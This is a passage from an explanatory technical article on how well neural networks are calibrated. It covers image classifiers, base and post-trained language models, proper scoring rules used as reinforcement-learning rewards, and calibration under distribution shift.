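Suppose the model is 70% confident in "Paris" on a type of question where such answers are right 60% of the time. The correction requires $e^\tau = 0.643$. If the first token is "Paris", it determines the answer's meaning, and its probability is multiplied by 0.857. If the first token is "Rome", its probability is multiplied by 1.333. If it is "The", and the answer is still 70% likely to be Paris, its probability stays the same.

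The paper proves that a small circuit can compute the new probabilities from the old ones and the values of $g$. So the correction is easy to represent if the model can easily compute how likely each meaning is before it starts to answer, even if it can't identify the right answer. The paper assumes the remaining step, that pretraining finds every correction that is easy to learn.

This explanation covers base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Reinforcement learning from human preferences does not minimise a proper loss, so the equivalence gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards. The same is true when a model reasons at length before answering, because it usually cannot predict its final answer before it starts reasoning. Even for base models, the assumption has to hold on each set of questions separately, because a model could be calibrated over its training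 data as a whole while being overconfident on trivia and underconfident on arithmetic.

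## Are trained neural networks calibrated in practice?

Some trained networks are well calibrated and others are badly overconfident. Much of the difference depends on how often training repeats the same data and which loss or reward it optimises.

With more than two classes, most studies check calibration only for the top prediction. A network's confidence is the probability it assigns to its most likely class, and the calibration error measures the difference between confidence and the frequency of correct answers.

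### Image classifiers from 2017 to 2021

In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on binary tasks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, reported that this was no longer true. Their best-known example is a wide residual network, a convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers. They trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. According to Bai and colleagues, its average confidence was 87% but its accuracy was 72%. The calibration error with fifteen bins was 15%, equal to the gap between confidence and accuracy, as one would expect if the network was overconfident at every level of confidence.

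The table gives some of their results. The last column is the reduction in test cross-entropy from temperature scaling.

| Network | Dataset | Test error | Calibration error | After temperature scaling | Loss removed (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet 5 | CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% | 0.008 |
| Wide ResNet 32 | CIFAR-100 | 28.0% | 15.0% | 2.3% | 0.287 |
| ResNet 110 | CIFAR-100 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.3% | 0.454 |
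| ResNet 110 | CIFAR-10 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.118 |
| ResNet 152 | ImageNet | 22.3% | 5.5% | 1.9% | 0.030 |

LeNet, a much older and smaller design, made the most mistakes but had a fairly small calibration error. Temperature scaling, which changes only one number, reduced the loss of the CIFAR-100 residual networks by up to 0.45 nats. This is consistent with the square-root bound. Applied to whether the top answer is correct, the bound implies that the wide network's loss was at least 2 × 0.15² = 0.045 nats above the best possible, and temperature scaling alone reduced its loss by six times that amount.

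Guo and colleagues found that greater depth and width lowered the error rate but raised the calibration error. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, and weaker weight decay were also associated with worse calibration. Strengthening weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point of best accuracy. Guo and colleagues did not claim that any of these factors caused the miscalibration. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test cross-entropy rose, the same pattern that Soudry and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10.

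Four years later, calibration was much better. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The best were both accurate and well calibrated. They included vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to patches of an image, and MLP-Mixers, which also don't use convolutions. These two families remained better calibrated than the others after temperature scaling, so their advantage did not come only from a better average level of confidence.

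Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. The amount of pretraining data made little difference to calibration. For one BiT residual network, the calibration error after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with 1.3 million pretraining images, 0.0182 with 12.8 million and 0.0185 with 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters, but they did not isolate its effect.

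Comparisons this fine depend on the estimator. Among the BiT models, more accurate networks appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins, because sampling noise inflates the estimated calibration error less for accurate models. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) shows that trivial recalibration methods can also look state-of-the-art when a study reports only accuracy and calibration error. For example, the wide residual network would look well calibrated if it kept its predicted classes and always reported 72% confidence. Chidambaram and Ge therefore recommend reporting the cross-entropy as well.

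Small differences in calibration may also matter less than differences in accuracy. Minderer and colleagues considered a user who can ignore an uncertain prediction for a fixed penalty. They compared two BiT models, one with an error rate 0.08 lower and the other with a calibration error 0.009 lower. The more accurate model gave the user a lower overall penalty unless the user ignored more than about 70% of the predictions.

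### The calibration generalisation gap

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, offer an account that reconciles most of these results. They split the calibration error on test data into two parts:

$$\mathrm{CE}_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \mathrm{CE}_{\text{train}} + \big|\mathrm{CE}_{\text{test}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{train}}\big|.$$

The inequality always holds, and it is useful because networks trained with cross-entropy showed two regularities. Their calibration error on the training set stayed close to zero, even while they misclassified many training images. The second term in the inequality, the calibration generalisation gap, was never larger than the difference between the test and training error rates. A network that makes about as many mistakes on training data as on test data should therefore be well calibrated on both.

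In the main experiment, networks had to distinguish cars from trucks in CIFAR-5m, which contains millions of synthetic images resembling those in CIFAR-10. Some networks passed 100 times through the same 10,000 images, and others saw a million different images once each. Both groups therefore processed a million images, and the difference was whether the images repeated.

A vision transformer trained on the repeated images was well calibrated for roughly the first thousand steps, with a calibration error below 0.05 on both training and test images, although its test error was above 20%. As it then began to memorise the training images, its error rate and calibration error on them went to zero, while its calibration error on test images rose until it was close to the test error. Among networks trained repeatedly on between 500 and 10,000 images, final calibration error grew linearly with test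 error. The single-pass network's calibration error stayed at or below 0.05 over a wide range of test errors. The calibration gap stayed within the error gap throughout training for all the architectures tested, including residual networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers.

When a network fully memorises its training set, its calibration error on new cases approaches its error rate, as it does in linear models that gradient descent trains without stopping. Calibration error and error rate are both zero on the training set, so in the limit both train-test gaps equal the test error rate.

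Good calibration on the training set before memorisation is the more informative finding. One would expect it if no simple adjustment of the network's outputs would lower the training loss. Not every model is well calibrated on its training data. With unlimited data, logistic regression on two overlapping classes has no generalisation gap of either kind, but its calibration error is 0.118 on both training and test data. Carrell and colleagues say that neither regularity is universal, and they leave open the question of exactly when each one holds.

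The account fits the results of Guo and colleagues, who trained their CIFAR networks with many passes over 45,000 images. ImageNet has 1.3 million training images, and a residual network trained on it had about a third of the calibration error of its CIFAR-100 counterpart, at a similar test error. The account explains less of what Minderer and colleagues found. More pretraining data made the BiT models more accurate without improving their calibration. This is consistent with an upper bound, but the bound does not explain why vision transformers were better calibrated at the same accuracy.

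Later work supports parts of the account. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves that binned calibration error is similar on training and test data if, roughly, a broad family of statistics of the model's behaviour has nearly the same average on both. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* trained a ResNet-20 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with several optimisers, using either cross-entropy or a modified objective. Every version reached near-perfect accuracy and near-zero calibration error on the training data, so the differences on test images came from generalisation. The training result is a weak test of the first regularity, because any network that fits all its labels with near certainty would pass it.

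### Base language models

Base language models are usually trained for about one pass over a huge dataset, so their generalisation gap should be small. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* adds that people who train language models watch the validation loss and stop before it rises. People who train image classifiers often watch the error rate instead and keep training while the validation loss rises.

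The simplest test uses multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities for the tokens A, B, C and D form a forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the base version of GPT-4 as highly calibrated on part of MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, made calibration significantly worse. The two versions had about the same average accuracy on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, which suggests that post-training mainly changed how confident the model was.

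Calibration differed a lot even between assistants from the same company. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were correct 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were correct only 55% of the time.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a short derivation of why pretraining favours one form of calibration. The paper measures this form on the set of all texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. If $m$ is the model's total probability for this set and $r$ is the set's frequency in real text, the miscalibration is $\delta = |m - r|$.

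Now multiply the probability of every text in the set by a factor $s$, and rescale so that all probabilities again add up to 1. The cross-entropy becomes

$$L(s) = L(1) - r\log s + \log\big(1 + (s - 1)m\big),$$

and its slope at $s = 1$ is $m - r$. The size of the slope is therefore exactly $\delta$. With the figures from the previous section's "Paris" example, $m = 0.7$ and $r = 0.6$, the best factor is again 0.643, and it lowers the loss by 0.023 nats. Training that has reached a local minimum, in a class of models that can make such adjustments, must have $\delta = 0$.

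This is a weak form of calibration because it is measured at a single threshold, whereas the ordinary calibration error covers all levels of confidence. A model that gives every plausible text the same probability also has $\delta = 0$ at Kalai and colleagues' threshold, although it has learned nothing about which texts are true.

Calibration of this kind also does not prevent false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate is at least about twice its error rate at the simpler task of distinguishing valid statements from random errors, minus $\delta$ and a term that is small when there are many possible errors. For example, nothing else in the data predicts a person's birthday, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes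 no errors, but it does not reproduce the distribution of its training text, so its $\delta$ is large.

### From tokens to meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* predicts that a base model will be calibrated on the meanings of its answers if it can easily estimate, before it starts to write, how likely each possible answer is. The paper tests this in more than 650 experiments on models from Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families, ranging from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters.

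The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two trivia datasets. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 responses from the model and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the fraction of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence.

Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Model size made no significant difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Calibration also did not depend on accuracy, so a weak model can be well calibrated if its answers vary enough on the questions it often gets wrong.

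Base models were calibrated on mathematics questions when they had to answer at once, but underconfident when they reasoned step by step first. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always correct, but many individual responses reached a different one. If 30 of 50 responses agree for each question and the majority answer is always right, the confidence is 60% and the accuracy is 100%.

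The paper also tested the proposed mechanism more directly, by training small add-on modules for Qwen2.5 models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. Where the module predicted this distribution well, the model tended to be well calibrated. The test doesn't require correct answers, so it could flag likely miscalibration on questions that nobody has answered yet. The result is only a correlation, from one family of models and one mathematics dataset.

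### Which premise fails after reinforcement learning?

Pretraining minimises a proper loss. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the answer that the model happens to produce. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If option $k$ is correct with probability $p_k$ and the model chooses it with probability $v_k$, the expected reward is

$$\sum_k p_k v_k.$$

The expected reward is linear in the model's probabilities, so it is highest when the model always chooses the most likely option. With two options, it equals 1 minus the expected absolute loss, which is not strictly proper, as the first section explained. If one option is right 70% of the time, a model that chooses it 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.58, while a model that always chooses it gets 0.70. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that a model trained with this reward will be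 overconfident.

Many post-training methods also penalise departures from the base model, which slows the move towards certainty but does not stop it. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the base model, the best policy multiplies each base probability by $e^{p_k/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta = 0.2$, a calibrated probability of 0.70 becomes about 0.95.

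*Trained on Tokens* compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were both trained by minimising a proper loss, and both were fairly well calibrated. The third version, which was further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), was much worse calibrated. DPO trains a model to favour the response people preferred over one they rejected. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found the worst calibration in models trained with DPO, and proposed further fine-tuning to repair it.

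The errors can be large. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured a calibration error of 21.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and, on medical exam questions, 25.2% for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on example responses and then with DPO. The paper corrects such models using the confidence of a base model, without labelled data. This lowered the two errors to 7.0% and 5.4%. For GPT-4o, the base model was Gemma-3-12B, a small model from another company. Much of the miscalibration was therefore easy to remove, as it was for the image classifiers of 2017.

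However, post-training does not always make calibration worse. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower calibration errors than their base versions, at every size and with all three measures of confidence. The theory does not rule this out. Results also depend on the measure of confidence, which may be a token probability, the agreement between repeated answers or a number the model writes down. All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

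Benchmarks give the same incentive as a right-or-wrong reward. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that grading, a guess never scores lower than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, although the paper gives it as 2.

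This score is, up to a constant factor, one of the elementary threshold losses that make up every proper loss. Scoring with a single target therefore tests only whether the model's confidence is on the right side of $t$. Asking the same questions with many different targets would test the whole range of confidence.

### Proper scoring rules as rewards

If the failed premise is the missing proper loss, one remedy is to put a proper loss into the reward. Damani and colleagues did this in 2025 with a method called RLCR. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, the reward is

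$$R = a - (q - a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

The best confidence is $q = p$ for any answer. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues prove both results for a class of proper scoring rules.

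Not every proper scoring rule belongs to that class. If cross-entropy replaces the squared term, a model that states its confidence honestly earns, on average, $p$ minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. This is negative whenever $p$ is below about 0.65, so the model would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state a confidence of 0, which earns exactly 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* attributes the problem to cross-entropy having no upper limit. The relative weight of the two terms also matters. Doubling the squared penalty would make a deliberately wrong answer better whenever $p$ is below 1/2, even though that penalty is bounded.

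Other recent rewards for confidence are not proper, meaning they don't guarantee that an honest confidence earns the most. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives two examples from 2026. One penalises the absolute difference between the confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, and the other rewards a model for ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones. The paper also characterises the proper rewards that favour accuracy when the bonus for a correct answer may depend on the stated confidence.

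A different method works directly on the probabilities of a fixed list of options. *SanSi* (2026) trains a small decision model that samples an option $k$ and receives the reward $d_k - v_k$, where $d_k$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A correct answer thus earns less if the model was already confident, and a wrong answer costs more. Standard policy-gradient training weights the gradient of $\log v_k$ by the reward, so the average update is

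$$\sum_k v_k\,(d_k - v_k)\,\nabla \log v_k = \sum_k (d_k - v_k)\,\nabla v_k = -\nabla\,\tfrac12\sum_k (v_k - d_k)^2.$$

This is gradient descent on half the Brier score. Without the subtracted $v_k$, the same calculation gives gradient ascent on the probability of the correct option, which is the right-or-wrong reward from before.

In three training runs, *SanSi* compared this reward with ordinary supervised training:

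| Run | Calibration error, reward | Calibration error, supervised | Accuracy, reward | Accuracy, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.099 | 71.6% | 71.3% |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.079 | 71.7% | 72.0% |

On tasks similar to the training tasks, the calibration error was 0.129 with the reward, a modest improvement over 0.149 with supervised training. This doesn't show how much the subtracted term helps, because that would require a comparison with the right-or-wrong reward.

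*Narrow Decision Models* argues that reinforcement learning is unnecessary when the correct option is known, because minimising the proper loss directly has the same optimum and avoids sampling noise. Reinforcement learning is needed when only the outcome of the chosen action is visible. For example, a company that sends a message to the wrong department learns that the choice was wrong, but not which department was right.

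### When the data change

All the guarantees so far concern new cases from the same distribution as the training data. They extend to a different distribution only under strong assumptions. Suppose the true conditional probability $f^*$ stays the same, and no kind of input becomes more than $M$ times as common as before. The mean squared distance between $f$ and $f^*$ can then grow by a factor of at most $M$, so

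$$\mathrm{CE}_{\text{new}}(f) \le \sqrt{\frac{M\,\big(L(f) - L(f^*)\big)}{c}},$$

where the excess risk on the right is still the one on the old distribution. With an excess squared loss of 0.001 and $M = 20$, the bound is 0.14, the same as for a group that makes up 5% of the population. If the new inputs never occurred in training, no finite $M$ exists and the bound gives no guarantee. A change in $f^*$ itself is worse. If a new treatment lowers every patient's risk from 0.34 to 0.20, a model that was perfect before now has a calibration error of 0.14.

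Measured calibration usually gets worse under such shifts, but by varying amounts. Minderer and colleagues tested their image classifiers on ImageNet photographs with added blur, pixelation and other damage at five levels of severity. Error rates and calibration errors generally rose with severity, but calibration deteriorated more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixers than for the other model families. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images, but in most families they were better calibrated on heavily damaged images.

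They also tested the classifiers on new photographs, on drawings and sculptures, and on images chosen to be difficult. The families ranked largely as they had on ordinary images, and more accurate models were better calibrated. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues had compared methods for improving calibration and found that gains on familiar data did not necessarily carry over to shifted data. For example, a temperature fitted to clean images may not be right for damaged ones. The two results are compatible because Ovadia and colleagues compared calibration methods rather than architectures.

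Text models behave similarly. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, studied two early pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on three tasks, including paraphrase recognition. Both models had calibrated predictions on data like their training data. On harder data from other sources, their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of simpler models. Temperature scaling further reduced the error on data like the training data. Training with softened labels, which deliberately make a model less certain, reduced it on data from other sources.

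*Trained on Tokens* predicts that base language models will be miscalibrated on questions about common misconceptions. Much of their training text repeats these misconceptions, so a model's probabilities can match that text and still be far from the frequency of true answers.

Inputs far from the training data cause the most extreme overconfidence. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so along any straight line away from the data, its logits eventually change linearly with distance, and its confidence typically approaches 100%. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) tested image classifiers on random noise of very large magnitude. Average confidence was 99.1% for a CIFAR-10 network and 100% for a CIFAR-100 network, although the noise belonged to no class. Temperature scaling did not help, because dividing the logits by a constant does not lower confidence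 noticeably when they are large enough. Averaging predictions over plausible values of the last layer's weights lowered confidence to about 25% for both networks, because uncertainty about the logits also grows with distance and stops the averaged prediction from becoming certain.
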